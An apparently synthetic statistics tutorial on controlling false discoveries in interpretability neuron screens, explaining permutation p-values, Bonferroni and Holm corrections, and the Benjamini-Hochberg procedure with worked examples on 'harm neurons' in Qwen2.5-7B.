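# Controlling false discoveries when testing many neurons: permutation p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

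## Why do so many neurons seem to have a property by chance?

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, often search for neurons with a particular property. To find the neurons in a language model that respond to harmful requests, for example, a researcher records every neuron's activity on a set of prompts and reports the neurons that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A language model can have a million neurons, so some of them score high by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. One standard remedy starts with a permutation test, which recomputes each neuron's score many times with the prompt labels shuffled to measure how high it can score by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects a list of neurons whose expected share of errors stays below a level the researcher chose in advance.

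### Neurons, features and screens

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. In the Qwen and Llama families the MLP multiplies its input x by two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection. It applies a nonlinear function σ to the gate result, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses a third matrix, the down projection, to return to the original size:

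MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Researchers define a neuron in this formula in different ways. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for defending models against prompts that trick them into harmful answers, counts each row of the gate and up matrices as a neuron. The neuron's activation is the dot product of that row with x, a single number for each token. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with two such matrices of 18,944 rows, which makes 1,060,864 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the activation one step later, after the gate and up results are combined and before the down projection. By that definition, the same model would have half as many neurons, 530,432. Either definition works for a screen, as long as the number of tests used in the statistics matches the number of neurons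 tested.

A concept need not correspond to a single neuron, so many researchers work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and its activation, like a neuron's, is one number per token. The case for abandoning neurons now looks weaker, because Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of roughly a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from SAE features. The statistics are the same for both, so "unit" here means any neuron or SAE feature that a researcher tests individually.

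A screen starts with a property and a set of labeled prompts. To find neurons that respond to harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues took 200 harmful prompts from one public collection and 200 ordinary instructions from another, and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of each prompt. The researcher then gives each neuron a score that measures the property, and reports the high scorers. A simple score is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on benign ones. Another common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a randomly drawn benign prompt does; 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Zhao and colleagues applied several statistical filters and then kept the 1,000 or 2,500 neurons with the highest AUROC. Screens of SAE features follow the same pattern. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder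 Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a practice of ranking features by correlations, by differences in class means or by a separate test for each feature.

### What a p-value measures

Two hundred prompts are a small sample of the harmful requests people could write. If a neuron has nothing to do with harm, its activations follow the same distribution on harmful and benign prompts, but its two sample means will still differ somewhat because the two sets contain different sentences. A score therefore means little until we know how large a score such a neuron would get by chance.

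The null hypothesis is the test's exact assumption about a unit that lacks the property. Here, it is that the neuron's activations have the same distribution under both labels. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For example, suppose a neuron's mean activations under the two labels differ by 0.3. If a neuron without the property would show a difference of 0.3 or more in 2% of such samples, then p = 0.02. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05 will sometimes reject it for a unit that lacks the property. This error is a false positive. A screen's power is the share it reports, on average, of the units that have the property.

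Methods for controlling false discoveries depend on knowing how p-values are distributed for units without the property. Under this null hypothesis, if scores vary continuously, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. It falls below 0.05 with probability 0.05, below 0.5 with probability 0.5, and so on for every threshold. To see why, let c be the score that a unit without the property exceeds with probability t. The p-value is at most t exactly when the score is at least c, which happens with probability t. Where uniformity fails, Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, recommend erring towards p-values that are too large, which understates the evidence.

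A unit without the property is as likely to get a p-value between 0 and 0.01 as one between 0.50 and 0.51. Very small p-values are therefore rare for any one such unit, but a large enough collection of these units will contain some.

### The arithmetic of a million tests

Suppose that none of the 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B has the property. This case is called the global null. Each neuron passes a test at the 0.05 level with probability 0.05, and so the expected number of false positives is

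0.05 × 1,060,864 ≈ 53,000.

That is about twenty times as many neurons as the longest list that Zhao and colleagues used for this model. Correlation between neurons does not change the average, because expected values add up regardless, but it does change how far the count in a particular study strays from 53,000. Tightening the threshold to 0.001 still leaves about 1,060 false positives, enough to fill a table of "harm neurons" many times over, each with a p-value that would look convincing on its own.

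The global null is an extreme case. In general, if m₀ neurons lack the property, an average of 0.05 × m₀ of them will pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, and m₀ may be well below the total number of neurons. Zhao and colleagues report that activations on their harmful and benign prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron, which would make m₀ small for that contrast. For a property that only a few hundred neurons could plausibly have, m₀ nearly equals the total, and the expected number of false positives is close to 53,000.

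### Counting the errors

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the outcomes of m tests by whether the null hypothesis is true and whether the test rejects it. The table below uses the paper's notation, with numbers invented for a case where 10,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B have the property, the researcher reports every neuron with p ≤ 0.05, and the screen has 80% power.

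| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the property (null true) | V = 52,543 | U = 998,321 | m₀ = 1,050,864 |
| Has the property (null false) | S = 8,000 | T = 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | R = 60,543 | 1,000,321 | m = 1,060,864 |

In a real study, the researcher sees only the bottom row. They know the length of the list, R, but not how many of its entries are false discoveries (V) and how many are true ones (S).

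The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the fraction of neurons on a particular list that are false discoveries, V/R, or zero if the list is empty. In the table it is 52,543/60,543, or 87%. Every neuron on that list has a p-value of 0.05 or less, yet a neuron picked from it at random probably lacks the property. This can happen because a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

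The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the list contains at least one false discovery, P(V ≥ 1). With m independent tests at the 0.05 level under the global null, the FWER is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for ten tests and over 99% for a hundred. The simplest way to keep the FWER below 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which means reporting only units with p ≤ 0.05/m. For Qwen2.5-7B, that threshold is about 0.00000005.

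A threshold this strict greatly reduces the test's power. Suppose a neuron's true mean activation is 0.4 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts than on benign ones, a moderate difference, and the screen uses 200 prompts of each kind. By the usual normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects this difference about 99% of the time. After the Bonferroni correction, the test detects it only about 9% of the time.

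Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the average of the false discovery proportion over repetitions of the study, each with a fresh sample of prompts. It is an average because no procedure that ever reports anything can guarantee a low proportion every time. If no unit has the property, a single report makes the proportion 100%. Under this global null, the FDR equals the FWER, since the proportion is 1 whenever the list contains anything and 0 otherwise. An FDR of 0.05 then means that the list is empty in 95% of repetitions. When some units do have the property, the FDR can be far lower than the FWER, because one false discovery among a hundred true ones makes the proportion in that repetition only about 0.01. Any method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR, but not the reverse, so a method that controls only the FDR can use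 a looser threshold and find more units with the property.

Which error rate to control depends on what the researcher will do with the list. Storey and Tibshirani note that researchers in early studies of genetic linkage expected one or very few true locations, and a single false one could waste a great deal of work, so they guarded against any error at all. A neuron screen is usually closer to Benjamini and Hochberg's example of screening chemicals for drug development, where the list is a set of candidates for a second round of tests. A few false leads waste a few experiments, while a missed candidate is never tested again. Too large a share of false leads would still overwhelm the second round, so the researcher needs to limit that share. A researcher who has 200 neurons from a procedure with an FDR of 5%, and who plans to switch each one off and watch the model's answers, can expect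 about ten of them to be there by chance. If a paper's whole argument depends on one particular neuron, a low average error over the list gives poor protection, and the FWER is more suitable.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of what happens without a correction comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies divide the head into small volumes called voxels and test each for a change in a signal related to blood oxygen. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They presented the result as a poster at that year's Human Brain Mapping conference, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*.

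The analysis compared the signal while a photograph was on display with the signal during rest. It used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and ignored groups smaller than three voxels, a kind of safeguard then common in the field. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. The journal version of the study by Bennett and colleagues also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column. About eight voxels should pass by chance at that threshold, so 16 is somewhat high. The excess may have arisen because the software had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels pass or fail together, and because the researchers had left out the usual correction for correlation over time.

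Bennett and colleagues then repeated the comparison twice, controlling the FDR with the Benjamini-Hochberg method and then controlling the FWER. Neither analysis found any active voxels, at the 0.05 level or even at 0.25. The salmon study was meant to expose the failure to correct for multiple comparisons, which was common. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant fMRI articles from 2008 had made the correction, but at one conference poster session they counted only 9 of 42 researchers who had. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to neural networks, with an example in which uncorrected tests find traces of sentiment in a language model with random weights.

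A threshold of 0.001 can also work reasonably well. Storey and Tibshirani discuss a study of breast tumours that tested 3,226 genes at this threshold and reported 51. About three would have passed by chance, so perhaps 6% of the list was false, whereas every voxel on the salmon's list was. The threshold sets the share of null units that pass, but the share of the list that is false also depends on how many real effects there are to find. To hold the FDR at a chosen level, a procedure must therefore set its threshold using the p-values themselves, as the Benjamini-Hochberg rule does.

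## How does a permutation test turn a neuron's score into a p-value?

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule takes one p-value per neuron. The scores that chance can produce differ between neurons, since some have activations that barely vary and others stay near zero on most prompts and spike on a few. A permutation test therefore uses each neuron's own recorded activations. If a neuron behaves the same way on harmful and benign prompts, the labels carry no information about its activations, so the researcher can shuffle the labels to see what scores chance produces.

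The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) recounts his example of a colleague who claimed to taste whether the milk had gone into a cup before the tea. Fisher prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a colleague who is only guessing gets every cup right with probability 1/70.

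### An example with eight prompts

Suppose a neuron's activations are 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9 on four harmful prompts and 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on four benign ones. The harmful activations sum to 6.3, and the difference in means is 0.95. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the total of all eight activations, 8.8, so a higher harmful sum always means a larger difference in means, and the test can compare harmful sums instead.

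Only two of the 70 possible splits reach 6.3: the real split, and one that swaps the 0.9 for the 1.2 and gives 6.6. The next highest sum is 6.0, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. A two-sided test also counts the splits in which the harmful prompts fall at least as far below the benign ones, which gives 4/70.

With 200 prompts of each kind there are about 10¹¹⁹ splits, far too many to list, so the researcher draws a random sample of them:

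1. Compute the neuron's score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels across the prompts, keeping the number of each label the same.
3. Recompute the score with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as large as the real one. Call this count b, and set p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

For example, if 14 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, p = (14 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.015. The procedure works with any score, including a difference in means or an AUROC.

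For some scores, a formula replaces the shuffling. Many SAE features are exactly zero on most prompts, so a natural score is the number of harmful prompts on which the feature fires at all. Under shuffling, this count follows the hypergeometric distribution. If a feature fires on three of eight prompts and all three are among the four harmful ones, the p-value is 5/70, because five of the 70 ways to label four of the eight prompts harmful include those three. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses this distribution to screen 16,384 SAE features for those that fire more often on one set of protein sequences than on another. It converts each count to a z-score using the hypergeometric mean and variance, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

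### Why the p-value is valid

The test assumes that the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent prompts satisfy this assumption if the neuron's activations have the same distribution under both labels, but prompts that share a template or source may violate it.

If the null hypothesis is true, the labels are exchangeable, so randomly shuffling them before the analysis would not change the distribution of the data. We can therefore treat the real labeling as a random shuffle. The B labelings that the researcher draws afterwards are also random shuffles, because shuffling a shuffled list gives another random shuffle. All B + 1 labelings are then independent random draws, so the real labeling's score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores.

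The p-value is the rank of the real score, counted from the top, divided by B + 1. If no scores are tied, then for any whole number k from 1 to B + 1,

P( p ≤ k/(B + 1) ) = k/(B + 1).

For any number of shuffles B, the p-value of a neuron without the property is uniformly distributed over a set of evenly spaced values, as it should be. With 19 shuffles, such a neuron gets p = 0.05 when its real score is higher than all 19 shuffled scores, which happens one time in 20. A small B does limit how small the p-value can get. A shuffled score that ties the real one is counted as if it were higher, so ties can only make the test more cautious.

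Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that the proof also requires that combining any two permitted shuffles gives another permitted shuffle. The set of all shuffles meets this condition, but some restricted sets do not. Researchers have sometimes used only "balanced" shuffles, which draw each new group equally from the two original groups. In the eight-prompt example, 36 of the 70 splits are balanced. The real split is not one of them, and each of the 36 cancels out any chance difference between the original groups. Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests based on balanced shuffles reject too often.

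### The added 1

The plain proportion of shuffles that reach the real score, p = b/B, produces too many false positives when used as the p-value, even though it is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that the researcher would get from using every possible split. Phipson and Smyth (2010) demonstrated this problem in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* and found the plain proportion in many published algorithms and software tools for genomics.

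By the rank argument, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B when the null hypothesis is true. The plain proportion therefore equals zero with probability 1/(B + 1), and it falls at or below a threshold α with probability

P( b/B ≤ α ) = (⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1),

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For α = 0.05 this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. In a single test with 1,000 shuffles, the excess hardly matters.

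The added 1 matters a great deal in a screen, because a p-value of zero passes every threshold. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes get p = 0 even if none differs between the groups. With the same number of shuffles for each of the 1,060,864 neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, about 1,060 neurons would get p = 0 by chance. They would all pass the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at any level. With the added 1, the same neurons get p = 1/1,001.

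The added 1 counts the real labeling, which is itself one of the possible splits. In the eight-prompt example, it is one of the two splits counted in 2/70. A complete enumeration always includes the real labeling, so its p-value can never be zero. When the shuffles are random draws that may repeat, the formula gives slightly too large a p-value. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the real score, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. With 10¹¹⁹ possible splits, the difference is negligible.

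Recent papers differ in whether they add the 1. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training, adds it. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) screens brain voxels with a permutation test followed by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and describes its p-values as the plain proportion, without the added 1. If the code follows that description, any voxel whose score no shuffle reached would get a p-value of 0 and pass automatically.

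### Shuffling a million neurons at once

The language model has to process each prompt only once. The researcher stores the activations in a matrix A, with one row per prompt and one column per neuron, and writes the labels as a column of weights w: 1/200 for each harmful prompt and −1/200 for each benign one. The product Aᵀw is then the difference in means for every neuron at once. Placing the real labels and the B shuffled versions side by side in a matrix W gives all the scores in a single product:

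S = AᵀW.

Each row of S holds one neuron's real score and its B shuffled scores. For 400 prompts, 1,060,864 neurons and 1,000 shuffles, computing S takes about 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. S would have about a billion entries, but the researcher can work through the neurons in blocks and keep only the count b for each neuron.

The same shortcut works for some scores that involve training a classifier. *Excess Separability* uses a linear classifier whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle requires only one matrix-vector product. It estimates that the shuffling stage would take seconds on a laptop for 1,000 prompts in each set, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles. With logistic regression, the researcher must refit the classifier after each shuffle.

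Using the same shuffles for all neurons also preserves the correlations between them. A shuffle changes the labels on prompts but leaves each prompt's activations unchanged. If two neurons tend to fire on the same prompts, their shuffled scores rise and fall together, just as their real scores would in a new sample. Shuffling separately for each neuron would still give each one a valid p-value but would lose these correlations.

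A test that looks at many units together is fair only if each shuffle gives every unit the same shuffled labels, which preserves the units' joint behaviour. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) computes the difference in mean activation for every SAE feature and takes the largest, 31.55. It then takes the largest difference over all features in each of 200 label shuffles. These maxima average 1.43, and none reaches 31.55, so p = 1/201. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to layers, using one shuffle across all layers of a network and comparing the best-matching pair of layers each time.

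### Welch's t-test and the Mann-Whitney test

Many screens use a standard test with a ready-made formula instead. Welch's t-test divides the difference in means by an estimate of its standard error:

t = (mean_h − mean_b) / √( s_h²/n_h + s_b²/n_b ),

where s_h² and s_b² are the variances of the activations on harmful and benign prompts, and n_h and n_b are the numbers of prompts. A t distribution then supplies the p-value. Zhao and colleagues used this test to get a p-value for every neuron. It is fast and can give very small p-values without any shuffling, but they depend on the t distribution being accurate far out in its tail, where the strict thresholds of a large screen lie. Activations with extreme outliers make that doubtful. In the eight-prompt example Welch's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.014, half the exact permutation value.

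Some studies compute t without using its p-value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) keeps the 1% of units with the highest t in a comparison of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) keeps the top 5% of neurons in each module. Such a rule selects the same number of units whether or not any of them has the property, so it does not control any error rate.

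The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, replaces the activations with their ranks, so a single outlying activation can't dominate the result as it can dominate a mean. The test's statistic U is the number of pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt in which the harmful prompt has the higher activation. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC, so a permutation test on the AUROC is a Mann-Whitney test. In the example, the harmful prompt has the higher activation in 15 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Two of the 70 splits have an AUROC at least that high, so p is again 2/70.

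If there are no ties, the shuffled distribution of U depends only on the numbers of prompts, so the researcher can compute it once and use it for every neuron. It has mean n_h n_b/2 and variance n_h n_b(n_h + n_b + 1)/12. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a neuron without the property has a standard deviation of 0.029 around 0.5. By the normal approximation, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B would need an AUROC of about 0.65, or 5.3 standard deviations above chance, to pass the Bonferroni correction. The approximation has less theoretical support that far from the mean. *Cramér-type moderate deviation for double index permutation statistics* (2026) bounds its relative error only up to the sixth root of the smaller sample size, which for 200 prompts is about 2.4 standard deviations. The researcher can avoid the approximation by counting the rank arrangements exactly.

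### Equal means with unequal variances

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that a neuron's activations have the same distribution under both labels, but a researcher who reports "harm neurons" usually means that their mean activation is higher on harmful prompts. If a neuron has the same mean under both labels but its activations vary more on harmful prompts, both the null hypothesis and the researcher's claim are false.

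Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, work out what happens in large samples. If the two means are equal, the real difference in sample means has variance

σ_h²/n_h + σ_b²/n_b,

where σ_h² and σ_b² are the true variances. Shuffling mixes the two groups, and the shuffled differences have a variance of approximately

σ_h²/n_b + σ_b²/n_h.

The sample sizes are swapped between the two expressions, so they agree if the groups are the same size or the variances are equal. Otherwise, the test can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 3 on 50 harmful prompts and 1 on 350 benign prompts. The real difference then has twice the standard deviation of the shuffled differences, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects about 21% of the time when the true means are equal. At the Bonferroni threshold for Qwen2.5-7B, the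 same neuron would pass with a probability of about 0.4% instead of the intended 0.000005%. If the larger group is the more variable one, the test rejects too rarely and misses real differences. Chung and Romano also warn that the test can support a higher mean on harmful prompts when the true mean is lower.

The remedy is to studentise the score by dividing it by its estimated standard error. For a difference in means, this means using Welch's t and recomputing its numerator and denominator after each shuffle. If the true means are equal, the studentised score is approximately standard normal in large samples under both the real and the shuffled labels, so the mismatch disappears. Janssen proved this for means in 1997, and Chung and Romano extended it to medians and many other quantities. If a neuron's activations have the same distribution in both groups, the test remains exact at any sample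 size. A researcher can still compute the studentised score for all neurons with matrix products, one for the activations and one for their squares.

With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, studentising the difference in means doesn't change a neuron's p-value, because the difference and Welch's t rank the possible splits in the same order. Equal groups therefore protect a claim about means, but not claims based on other scores. Chung and Romano simulated a permutation test on the difference in medians, with 401 observations in each group and normal distributions that had the same median but different variances. At the 0.05 level, the plain test rejected equal medians 22% of the time and the studentised test 5.3%. With groups of 13 and 21, even the studentised test rejected 15% of the time.

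The AUROC has a similar weakness. If a neuron's activation on a harmful prompt is equally likely to be above or below all its activations on benign prompts, its true AUROC is 0.5. Yet with 200 prompts of each kind, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level rejects about 9% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues give a studentised version for testing whether the AUROC itself differs from 0.5.

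Studentising can give a rarely firing unit a huge score for a trivial difference, because the unit's standard error can be very small. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses the raw difference to compare maxima because the standardised scores were larger under random labels than under the real ones. This is mainly a problem when a test compares scores across units. When each unit is compared only with its own shuffles, the inflation affects both the real and the shuffled scores.

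### Sign flips for paired prompts

Prompts often come in pairs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one that differs by a few words. The two activations in a pair are then related, so the natural permutation test swaps labels only within pairs. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this difference, so each random shuffle reverses the sign for each pair independently with probability 1/2. The score is the mean difference, and the formula for p stays the same.

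With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. If the eight prompts in the earlier example had formed four pairs in the order listed, the differences would be 0.9, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6. All four are positive, so only one of the 16 patterns gives a mean as high as the real one, and p = 1/16, the lowest value possible with four pairs. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) goes through all 4,096 sign patterns for twelve test items.

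Pairing can reveal an effect that variation between prompts would otherwise hide. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how strongly the first step of training on insecure code pushes a language model towards misaligned answers, and compared this with the first step of training on the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 clusters of prompts, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.99, and their distributions overlapped heavily, with an AUROC of 0.54. A Mann-Whitney test, which ignores the pairing, would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.2. But the paired difference was positive in 69% of clusters, and the sign-flip test gave p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible with 10,000 flips.

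*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* compares grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical versions, but it applies Welch's test, which treats the two sets as independent. If a neuron's activations on the two versions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the test's standard error is about three times too large. The neuron's t-statistic is then too small, and the neuron can rank below one that responds less consistently.

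The sign-flip test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, as they are whenever the two members of each pair are exchangeable. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that if the differences only average zero but have finite variance, the test is still approximately valid in large samples. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) describes a studentised version for paired data, which earlier studies recommended based on theory and simulations. As with ordinary shuffles, the researcher applies each pattern of flips to every neuron at once.

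## How does the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure choose which neurons to report?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) uses the p-values from all the neurons to set the threshold for reporting a neuron. The threshold is looser when many of the p-values are small.

The researcher first chooses q, the false discovery rate they will accept, such as 0.05. With m neurons, the rule that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed is:

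1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m.
3. Report the k neurons with the smallest p-values. If no k meets the condition, report nothing.

*Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010) traces the rule to work by Eklund in the early 1960s, before the false discovery rate was introduced. The 1995 paper added the proof that the rule controls the FDR. In interpretability, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, replaced parts of a model's input with random substitutes, computed randomization p-values with the added 1, and applied BH. They tested parts of the input rather than neurons, but the statistics are the same.

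### An example with ten neurons

Suppose a screen of ten neurons gives the p-values below, and we set q = 0.05. The last column is for Holm's method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction.

| Rank k | p-value | BH threshold, kq/m | Holm threshold, q/(m − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
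| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 0.0500 |

The largest k that meets the condition is 5, so BH reports five neurons. The third is among them even though its p-value, 0.016, is above its threshold of 0.015, because misses at ranks below the largest k have no effect. Statisticians call BH a step-up method. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, recommends starting the search at the largest p-value and working backwards. A program that starts at the smallest p-value and stops at the first miss would report only two neurons here.

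With no correction, the researcher would report the six neurons with p ≤ 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for every p-value to q/m = 0.005, which leaves two neurons to report.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it relaxes the threshold after each discovery. It compares the smallest p-value with q/m, the next with q/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the third neuron and reports the same two as Bonferroni. It controls the family-wise error rate because, with probability at least 1 − q, all m₀ neurons without the property have p-values above q/m₀. When this happens, the method makes no false discoveries. At most m − m₀ neurons come before the first neuron without the property, so that neuron's threshold is at most q/m₀, and the method stops at or before that neuron. This argument holds however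 the p-values depend on each other.

Holm's method always reports at least as many neurons as Bonferroni, but rarely more in a large screen. After 1,000 discoveries among the 1,060,864 neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, Holm's threshold is only 0.1% higher than Bonferroni's. Hemerik compares the methods on 279 possible predictors of house prices, where Bonferroni and Holm each select 36 and BH selects 58.

### Why the threshold grows with the list

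At a threshold t, the expected number of false positives is m₀t. The researcher doesn't know m₀, but it can't exceed m, so mt is a safe overestimate. The researcher does know how many neurons pass the threshold. If this number is R(t), the ratio

mt / R(t)

is a cautious estimate of the share of the list that is false. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their rule reports as many neurons as possible while keeping this ratio at or below q.

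In the example, up to 0.5 neurons on average should pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Six pass, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 8.3%. At 0.031, six still pass and the share is 5.2%. At 0.025, five pass and the share is exactly 5%, so BH stops there and reports those five neurons.

This also explains how the third neuron gets onto the list. A list that ended at 0.016 would have an estimated false share of 0.16/3, or 5.3%, which is too high. Raising the threshold to 0.025 adds two neurons but only 0.09 expected false positives, so the share falls to 0.25/5, or 5%. If the fourth and fifth neurons had p-values of 0.2, the third would drop off the list even though its own p-value would be the same.

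For a larger example, suppose 10,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B have a true mean activation 0.4 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts, and the screen uses 200 prompts of each kind. By the normal approximation, the BH threshold is about 0.00036. The screen then finds about 7,300 of the 10,000 neurons, along with about 380 false discoveries, while Bonferroni finds about 900 of the 10,000. The BH threshold is stricter when there are fewer real effects. If BH reports only one neuron, its p-value must be at most q/m, the Bonferroni threshold.

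### Adjusted p-values

Software usually gives the result as adjusted p-values. A neuron's BH-adjusted p-value is the smallest q at which BH would report it. For the neuron at rank i, this is the smallest value of

m p₍ₖ₎ / k

over all ranks k from i to m. Reporting every neuron whose adjusted p-value is at most q gives the same list as the three-step rule.

In the example, the adjusted values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.0475, 0.0475, 0.048, 0.052, 0.29, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.88. For the third neuron, 10 × 0.016/3 is 0.053, but the adjusted value is 0.0475 because the fourth neuron has a smaller result, 10 × 0.019/4 = 0.0475. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is mp, capped at 1, which is 0.16 for the third neuron.

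Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the other p-values in the screen, and that the researcher must choose q without looking at the data. If a researcher sees that the sixth neuron has an adjusted p-value of 0.052 and then raises q to 0.06 to include it, the guarantee for 0.06 no longer holds.

### Why the false discovery rate stays below q

The ratio mt/R(t) explains the rule but does not prove that it works, because BH chooses t after looking at the p-values. A threshold chosen because its ratio is low enough might have a false share higher than that ratio. Benjamini and Hochberg proved by induction on the number of tests that the rule works. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a shorter proof that changes one p-value at a time. It assumes that the p-values of units without the property are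 uniform, independent of each other, and independent of the remaining p-values.

Let R be the number of units BH reports. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so

FDR = Σ E[ 1{BH reports unit i} / R ],

where the sum runs over the m₀ units without the property, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is that R itself depends on p_i.

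To get around this, replace p_i with 0 and run BH again. Let R_i be the number of units it now reports. R_i depends only on the other p-values, and it has a useful property, which *Almost Controlled* (2026) calls the leave-one-out identity:

BH reports unit i exactly when p_i ≤ qR_i/m, and in that case R = R_i.

Suppose first that BH reports unit i. Its p-value is then at or below the BH threshold, so lowering it to 0 doesn't change how many p-values are at or below that threshold or any higher one. Therefore R_i = R. Conversely, suppose p_i ≤ qR_i/m. Restoring the real p_i leaves R_i p-values at or below qR_i/m, so BH still reports at least R_i units. It can't report more, because raising a p-value never increases the number of reported units.

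In the ten-neuron example, if we replace the third p-value with 0, the list still has five neurons. The original p-value, 0.016, is below 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, so BH reports the third neuron. If we instead replace the sixth p-value with 0, the list has six neurons, but the original p-value, 0.031, is above 6 × 0.005 = 0.030, so BH leaves the sixth neuron out.

Now fix the other p-values, which fixes R_i at some number r. Since p_i is uniform and independent of the others, it falls at or below qr/m with probability qr/m. The expected contribution of unit i is therefore

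(1/r) × (qr/m) = q/m.
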